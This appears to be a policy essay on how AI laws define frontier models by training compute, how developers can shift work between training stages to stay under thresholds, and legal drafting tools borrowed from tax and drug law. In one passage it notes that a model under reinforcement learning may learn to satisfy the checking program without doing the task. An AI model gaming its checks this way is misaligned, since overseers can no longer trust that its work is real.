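The largest shift so far has been from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The state laws and the European Commission's guidelines count reinforcement learning towards total compute, so a developer can't hide compute there, but it can still get a more capable model from the same total. Epoch AI argues that adding up FLOP is misleading because a FLOP spent on one stage may improve a model far more than one spent on another.

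Its main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks o1's additional training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. By the scaling formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use for fine-tuning, 10% more pre-training would have lowered GPT-4o's error on ordinary text by only about 1.4%. The additional training may not explain the whole gain, since o1 also thinks for longer before it answers and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o.

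DeepSeek's experiments are easier to interpret because the company published more. Its R1-Zero model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this took 20% as much compute as pre-training, while DeepSeek's own chip-hour figures for R1 imply about 5%.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in about five months. Growth that fast has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's chips, but in July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Published shares still vary widely between models,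 as the contrast between EngGPT2 and Thomson showed.

Figures published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, show how much this matters for the law. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had assumed much higher figures.

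Anthropic attributes this mainly to better algorithms, and the totals depend on what the company counted. But if the totals are right, most of those models are not "frontier models" under California law, however capable they are. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. A less careful company with the same methods could release an equally capable model without a transparency report, even if it never intended to evade the rules.

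### A limit on pre-training alone

AI companies have recently begun to discuss limits that apply to one stage. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would base these partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the pre-training loss, the average error that pre-training reduces. A model with a lower loss predicts better, so a limit would forbid companies from training models whose loss is below a set figure.

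A loss limit has an advantage over a compute threshold, because a company can't get under it by training more efficiently. But the loss is measured before reinforcement learning starts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the publication of OpenAI's data but objects to relying on loss as a limit for this reason. Faisal gives the comparison, which scores OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability:

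| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but most of these figures are OpenAI's own.

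Kaplan worries more that a cap on pre-training could give companies an incentive to build smaller base models and train them harder afterwards, perhaps less safely. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to satisfy the checking program without doing the task properly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

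Companies could also evade the measure itself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit, though it could be almost as capable as before. An auditor would spot this easily, but might struggle with a company that switched to a different training objective for plausible technical reasons. Honest companies would be hard to compare too. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. A common test would have to correct for this.

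### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic paused one stage of development when it put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

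The delay applied to a single large run, while smaller-scale research continued and could improve the postponed run. If algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, six weeks of it is equivalent to about 11% more compute. The January run could therefore produce a somewhat stronger model than the November run would have with the same chips.

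The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, tried to estimate the net effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The group compared arrival dates with and without the delay across a wide range of assumptions, using its computer model of AI development, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

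The estimated delay of two to three days is about 6% of the 42 days that Anthropic waited, which implies that in the simulation the company makes up nearly all the lost time through other work. If progress depended entirely on the next large pre-training run, the delay would be close to the full six weeks. The estimate depends on the group's view of how easily other research can substitute for that run, which nobody has measured directly.

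The same group's other estimates suggest that the work that continues during a pause matters more than how long the pause lasts. Lifland expects that if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout the period of rapid progress, the main milestones would be delayed by two to four weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research at 15%, whichever stage the research concerns, and estimates that this would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. These estimates are highly uncertain and come from people who favour broad limits. It is still plausible that the cap would cause the longer delay, because it covers all capabilities research and so leaves a company much less to switch to.

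The delay could still be useful. Anthropic's stated aim was to gain time for security and alignment, and the estimate doesn't measure what the company did with that time. Anthropic also moved staff, which limited how much work shifted to other stages. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to safety projects. A rule that only banned large pre-training runs wouldn't require developers to move staff this way.

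### How much pre-training still matters

In early 2025, many people thought pre-training would soon stop mattering, which would leave limits on it with little value. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed to growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall" while companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. On this view, laws based on pre-training scale targeted a method the industry was leaving behind.

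OpenAI's data contradict the first half of that argument. The company published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) reads the data the same way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Only a few of the models came after the change of pace and the test covers only code, so the sevenfold figure could easily change as more models appear.

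Pachocki concludes more broadly that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later techniques mainly harness it. Epoch AI, which has done much to publicise the limits of compute counting, partly agrees. It describes pre-training compute as still a primary driver of ability, and notes that reasoning training works well only on a strong base model. Kaplan accepts that loss is a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pre-training, and treats that forecast as a minimum for what the finished model can do.

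These positions are compatible, because a limit on pre-training caps the quality of base models, while reinforcement learning gets more out of whatever base model exists. The limit would therefore start to hold back progress when further training on existing base models stops producing gains, and nobody knows when that will be. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that can match the best human researchers, which could then find ways around the limit. They still favour the limit because it would slow progress for a while and create a standard that companies could extend to other stages. That is reasonable as long as the standard does get extended. If companies or governments treated the first limit as sufficient, they would have slowed one stage while speeding up another that they understand less well.

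### A treaty with separate limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that covers more than one stage. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. It also counts all further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, whatever the developer calls it.

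That last provision is the most useful against a shift between stages. Without it, a company with a very large base model could carry on training it with up to 10^24 FLOP and describe the work as a new run. With it, the company gets a tenth of that. DeepSeek's conversion of V3 into R1 makes a good test. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the 147,000 chip-hours come to

147,000 × 3,600 × 0.5 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP,

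more than twice the limit. The treaty would have stopped a modification that passes easily under both the EU's one-third rule and the 15% rule. An AI developer could still do a good deal of reinforcement learning within 10^23, however, and Muennighoff's fine-tuning on 1,000 examples used about one ten-thousandth of that amount.

The boundary between pre-training and post-training is weaker for new models. Developers can mix reinforcement learning into pre-training, so a company could do most of it early in a new run and claim the higher pre-training limit. This would raise the company's limit tenfold at most, because the whole run must still fit within 10^24 FLOP. Splitting post-training into several rounds is more dangerous. Ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each fall under the post-training limit but would total 9 × 10^23. The limit works only if inspectors add up every round on the same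 model and its descendants, as a sound rule for downstream modifications would also require.

Neither limit restricts inference. The draft would let people keep using existing models, and at the 2023 exchange rates between training and inference compute, heavy inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 100 times more. Inspectors could see some of this use because the draft requires governments to monitor even fairly small clusters of AI chips, but it would still permit a cluster to generate thousands of attempts at one hard problem.

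MIRI's draft also bans research into more efficient training methods, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same ability within the compute limits. The ban would have stopped most of the progress that Anthropic could make during its six-week delay, but it would be by far the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but an improvement to a training algorithm may be a few lines of code that a researcher tested on a small cluster. Officials would also have to judge which ordinary computer science the ban covers.

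## Which ways of drafting close the gaps, and what do they cost?

MIRI's draft treaty combines exact limits on compute with a general ban on research into better algorithms, and most AI laws also mix exact and general wording. Legal scholars have studied how to choose between the two, and tax officials have long experience of how companies respond to each.

### Rules and standards

In law, a rule is an exact command, such as a speed limit, and a standard is a general one, such as "drive safely". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write, because officials have to settle their content in advance. With a standard, each person has to work out what it requires, and a court may later have to do the same. People are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

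The choice between a detailed rule and a general standard therefore depends largely on how many people will use the wording. Suppose a regulator spends $5 million writing a detailed rule, and each company then spends $20,000 applying it, compared with $200,000 on legal advice under a general standard. The rule saves each company $180,000, so it pays for itself once about 28 companies need it. A handful of frontier developers could manage with a standard, but the tens of thousands of people who fine-tune open models need a rule.

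This calculation leaves out people who study a rule to get round it. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls their method "creative compliance", or obeying the letter of a law while defeating its policy. In one of her examples, British employers paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance, a payroll tax. When the government extended the tax to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to paying in fine wine.

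Broader wording didn't stop British companies from keeping debts out of their group accounts. Before 1989, a parent company had to include a subsidiary in its accounts if it owned more than half the subsidiary's equity or controlled who sat on its board. Some parents set up an "orphan subsidiary" in which a bank held half the shares and half the board seats, but the parent's own directors had two votes each. The parent could then control the company without reporting its debts. In 1989 Parliament added a general test of whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded with joint ventures in which two owners held half each, so that neither could be said to have control.

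### Eight drafting tools

The table sets out eight ways to strengthen a definition against the five evasion routes.

| Tool | Where it is in use | Routes it blocks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or effect test beside a list | Chemical Weapons Convention; EU guidelines on AI | Relabelling | Companies dispute the purpose or effect |
| Early starting point | Drug ingredients; EU count of synthetic data | Starting late | Covers ordinary research; companies buy in the first steps |
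| Adding together linked work and affiliates | US tax law; New York and Illinois AI laws | Splitting | Independent firms have no common plan |
| General anti-evasion clause | Tax law; EU Digital Markets Act | All five, if deliberate | Officials must prove a motive and often hesitate to try |
| Ability test as a backstop | EU AI Act | Uncovered stages; some splitting | Results come only after training |
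| Itemised records | Drug ingredients; food supply | None alone, but they expose late starts, splitting and relabelling | Anonymous developers keep none; staff can falsify them |
| Updating by a regulator | EU AI Act | Uncovered stages, after a delay | Slow procedures and lawsuits |
| Duties on companies | State AI laws, in part | Relabelling; uncovered stages | New firms, outside modifiers and ventures that nobody formally controls |

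A list of regulated stages gives companies certainty, and a general phrase added to it covers what the drafters didn't foresee. *Constructing Compliance* (Picciotto, 2004), a paper on international tax, recommends combining broad principles with detailed rules that serve as examples. In an AI law, the general phrase should describe an effect on the model rather than a purpose, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed, so "pre-training, fine-tuning and other training" might leave out the generation of synthetic data.

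An early starting point for regulation burdens developers most when projects fail. A developer that generates data for ten projects and continues with one would need to keep records for all ten. Lawmakers can limit this burden by requiring only record-keeping until pre-training starts.

Records also help regulators trace a model from one company to another. Williams and colleagues point to EU food law, which requires each business to know who supplied a product and who bought it. If AI firms kept such records, a regulator could work out who had modified a model, even if no single firm knew the whole chain. Companies with staff could keep these records at little cost, but the requirement would be impossible to enforce against someone who uploads a model anonymously.

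### Joining linked steps together

American tax authorities often face companies that divide one deal into several. Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts can treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) describes three tests:

- The end-result test asks whether the parties intended from the outset to reach the final result. It requires proof of an agreement or understanding.
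- The interdependence test asks whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones.
- The binding-commitment test asks whether, at the first step, the parties were already bound to take the others. Courts seldom use it.

If a developer stopped a pre-training run halfway and paid a partner to finish it, the first two tests would probably treat the two halves as one run. They would not combine the work of Alder and Birch, the two unrelated companies that together passed 10^26 operations, because the companies had no agreement and Alder's published model was useful without Birch's training.

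Even a company with a plan can often escape the doctrine. In the 1988 *Esmark* case, the company had an overall plan and wanted to reduce its tax, but the Tax Court accepted its multi-step deal because each step had "permanent economic consequences". The Tax Adviser therefore advises taxpayers to give every step its own business purpose. An AI developer could easily do this, since publishing a half-trained model wins users and attracts researchers.

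A law that counts all the compute behind a model avoids these arguments. Treating formal partners as one developer is weaker because, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* acknowledges, it stops developers from splitting a project through open-weight releases only if they had a contract to do so.

Affiliate rules depend on control, which is the weakness that orphan subsidiaries exploited. California adds a developer's revenue to that of companies under common control. Two rich laboratories could each own half of a training company and argue that neither controlled it, so that their revenue would not be added to its own and it would stay below the $500 million floor. New York and Illinois make that argument harder with wording on joint ventures and groups "acting in concert."

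### A general clause against evasion

An anti-evasion clause lets officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid the rule. Australia has one for income tax, and the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms to split up their services to stay below its thresholds. Such a clause can cover every form of deliberate evasion, but it doesn't affect a company that moved work into reinforcement learning to get better models.

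British experience suggests how these powers weaken. In the *Ramsay* case, judges looked past the form of a circular series of transactions that was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. McBarnet found that later schemes took longer and came with a business purpose, carefully recorded in the minutes. AI developers would have a technical reason ready for almost any arrangement. Companies also ask regulators how they will apply a general principle, and each answer gives the companies another rule to work round.

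Regulators with the power to override literal compliance may not use it. From 1991, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel had this power when a company's accounts did not give a "true and fair" view. Ten years later, it had never used the power against creative compliance. It had used a related power, to make companies report the substance of their transactions, only once, against a small company.

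One reason for this caution is that a court case can backfire even if the government wins. In 1981 prosecutors convicted directors who had included in their accounts a company that they effectively controlled but hadn't fully acquired. Other companies then cited the case as grounds for leaving orphan subsidiaries out of their accounts. McBarnet notes that an untested power may deter companies more than a tested one, because they can't tell how far it reaches, but that the effect fades if officials never act.

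### Defining models by what they can do

An ability-based definition covers capable models that stay below a compute threshold, as most Claude models released in 2026 apparently did. Some of these definitions adjust as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers a model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Officials don't need to update either definition, and the number of covered models should stay small.

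California's SB 1047 briefly used a fixed performance level instead. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model reasonably expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This test widened the bill to include efficient models, but later amendments replaced it with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which excluded models that were cheap to train.

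A fixed level is better for known dangers, because a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a more capable one is released, whereas a moving level is better for unknown dangers, because regulators will have had time to learn about older models. American chemical law similarly treats a substance as "new" if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. An AI law could use a moving level to decide which models need general oversight, and fixed levels to cover particular dangerous abilities.

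However, a developer may have trouble finding out where a moving threshold stands if its rivals keep their best models private. Because nobody can measure a model's ability before training it, a compute threshold remains useful for early notice, with an ability test as a backstop.

Under a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, officials will use a classified assessment of cyber abilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners. A classified test is hard to train for, but developers can't check their own models against the threshold, and outsiders can't dispute where it lies. Companies therefore experience even an exact threshold as a standard rather than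 a precise rule.

### Keeping the numbers current

In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years, according to *Legal Considerations*.

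*Practical Principles* recommends updating thresholds regularly, such as every three or six months. American agencies normally can't work that fast. They have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did for chip export controls in October 2023. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the procedure.

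Courts may then reject an update. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a 2010 rule in which the Energy Department counted motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court upheld the rule in 2011 because the law was ambiguous and the department's interpretation was reasonable. Today the judges would decide for themselves which interpretation was better.

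Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly authorising an agency to define "frontier model". If it authorised the agency only to change the compute figure, the agency might be unable to respond when developers moved their effort to inference.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model is a poor unit for regulation because developers now update their models' weights almost weekly. It argues that laws could cover frontier companies instead. The duties would extend to all of a company's models, including internal ones, and to its research practices and security. *Practical Principles* similarly suggests regulating developers or "model families", since two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning.

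If duties apply to the whole company, a developer gains little by labeling a late stage of training as a new model or by moving work from training to inference. State laws partly take this approach. They require the developer itself to have a safety framework, but only if it trains a frontier model. Basing the duties on AI research spending instead would remove that condition, and auditors already know how to check spending.

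Such a trigger would miss a small firm that made a powerful model cheaply by distillation, and people who modify published weights. A laboratory could also avoid it by moving its riskiest work into a venture that it didn't formally control. And a retailer that spent heavily on software for recommending products could have to write a plan for preventing catastrophes. Company duties therefore work best when they are added to a model threshold and apply to firms that have already passed it.

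### A sample definition

A definition of training that uses several of these tools might read:

> Training a model means all computing, by anyone, that adjusts the model's parameters or that produces or selects material for adjusting them. It includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation, the generation of synthetic data and any other work with the same effect, whatever it is called and whenever it happens. It also includes the training of every earlier model whose parameters the model builds on, and of every rival version that the developer compared with it and discarded. Training begins when the developer first generates data for the model or first adjusts its parameters, whichever is earlier. Computing arranged mainly to avoid this definition counts as training.

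Suppose a company called Juniper plans to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP on synthetic data, 6 × 10^25 on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, above a threshold of 10^26. The table compares the sample wording with narrower wording that has the gap Juniper is trying to exploit.

| Route | What Juniper does | Narrow wording | Sample definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting late | Counts only from the first step of pre-training | 9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
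| Splitting | Has a partner do the reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Relabelling | Releases the model early and calls the reinforcement learning "maintenance" | 9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Uncovered stage | Skips the reinforcement learning and uses more inference for each answer | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Exemption | Calls a release to 20 million people a test | 1.2 × 10^26, but no report is due yet | The same |

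The sample puts Juniper over the threshold in the first three cases. In the splitting case, the law would still have to make someone responsible. It could choose whoever takes the total past the threshold, but exempt small modifiers by setting a minimum contribution.

The definition does not cover extra inference. Its last sentence is unlikely to help, because Juniper can truthfully say that customers wanted better answers. Only an ability test would cover Juniper's model. To prevent fake tests, the definition of deployment should limit how many users a test can have and how many days it can last.

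The broad wording also creates work for developers. If Juniper used a small model with a billion parameters to filter 15 trillion tokens of web text, the filtering would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.03% of the threshold. Juniper would still have to count it, because the filter "selects material". A flat allowance for minor work would be simpler. The words "for adjusting them" prevent a worse problem by excluding text that other people's chatbots happened to post on the web.

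### Where the comparisons break down

A molecule has a fixed identity, so two laboratories can test two samples and agree on whether they are the same drug. This lets the FDA ask whether a changed process still gives the approved product. However, each step of training changes a model's parameters, so a developer may save many versions of one model in a single run. Regulating from a list of known substances also works poorly for models, because each weekly update would count as new.

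Aircraft are a closer match, since airlines keep them for decades and modify them repeatedly. According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate covering both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. Minor changes need less scrutiny, and an extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. But engineers can calculate much of what a new wingtip will do, while nobody can yet predict the effects of a round of fine-tuning as well.

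Models are also easy to copy. In 1937 FDA inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine that had killed more than 100 people. Regulators can't recall published model weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. Limits on quantity work for chemicals because a factory needs more material to make more weapons. Training compute measures the effort of making the first copy of a model, and doesn't increase with the number of copies.

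Biology is an imperfect comparison, although it seems better than the others because pathogens copy themselves too. Screening software can recognise a dangerous virus's genetic sequence in an order for DNA, but no known pattern in a model's weights reliably shows that the model can help make a weapon. In one respect AI is easier to regulate than any of these fields, because computers can log each step of training automatically with little overhead.

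### Should AI have a drug-style approval system?

After the elixir deaths, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need authorisation before starting a training run above a compute threshold. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on requirements for release and on experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its use.

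An approval rule makes a company wait while lawyers argue about a definition, whereas a reporting rule lets it go ahead, so under approval the company no longer benefits from the uncertainty. Approval applies only above the threshold, however, and because it is more burdensome than reporting, it gives companies a stronger reason to stay just below. *Certified Safe* lists the possible inadequacy of a compute threshold as one of five main problems with approval, along with secret internal use, the difficulty of listing everything a safe model must do, the lack of reliable experiments, and the burden on innovation.

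Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell made the main academic case for caution in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that drug approval would fit frontier AI badly if governments copied it unchanged, because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, risks can spread from one system to another, and many parties share in building and using a model. They thought experience with other rules and better testing could overcome some of these problems.

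*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval would be constitutional in the United States and that Congress could let agencies write flexible rules. The second point is less secure, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic importance.

Political objections have since become more prominent. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that companies would capture an approval agency and that politicians would use it to punish firms they disliked. But he thinks the informal system that emerged in 2026 is worse. The June executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) emphasises. The government nevertheless used export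 controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the ban too complex to enforce and shut the models down for weeks. Londoño points out that a formal system would have provided published reasons and a right of appeal.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing requirements in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually perhaps need approval. This order is more practical than starting with approval, because a regulator can't fairly refuse a model until it can specify what the model has to pass.

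### The case against tight drafting

Broad definitions and anti-evasion clauses make it harder for honest companies to know what the law requires. A principle requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts to adopt because British accountants complained so strongly that it was too vague. Critics also argue that anti-evasion powers let officials condemn an arrangement after the event and treat similar companies differently. Picciotto adds that people who sincerely want to comply often understand the same rule in different ways, so a regulator may mistake an honest reading for evasion.

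In the United States, companies can ask a court to strike down a law that is too vague to give fair notice of what it forbids. Judges apply a stricter test to laws that may restrict speech than to business regulation with civil penalties. AI companies could invoke the stricter test because their products generate text. Phrases such as "mainly to avoid" in the sample definition would be obvious targets. A state might also face the federal government in court. The Justice Department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026).

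Small firms have the fewest lawyers, and a fixed compute threshold will cover more of them as training gets cheaper. Maldonado calls the resulting duties a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Williams and colleagues would limit the burden on firms that modify models by imposing duties only if the original model was already regulated and the firm had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards or had other reason to expect unacceptable risk. Heavy use of compute would be one sign of such risk, with a threshold that might start at 10% of the one for original developers. At 10^25 FLOP, that is about $11 million of computing, far beyond a hobbyist's budget. But this approach would miss Birch, as SB 1047's fine-tuning clause would have.

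A regulator with few staff may get less from a broad law than from a narrow one. A small team can check whether a compute report is consistent, but proving why a company arranged its work as it did requires internal messages, interviews and probably a lawsuit. If the team never brings a case, companies may assume it approves of what they do. The regulator would do better to apply an exact threshold to routine cases and keep the general clause for a few serious ones.

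Companies could reduce their uncertainty by asking for a ruling before they begin. British tax officials disliked such requests, which often described unnamed clients, because any answer could become the basis for the next scheme. But McBarnet found that the officials also valued the requests because they showed what tax advisers were planning.
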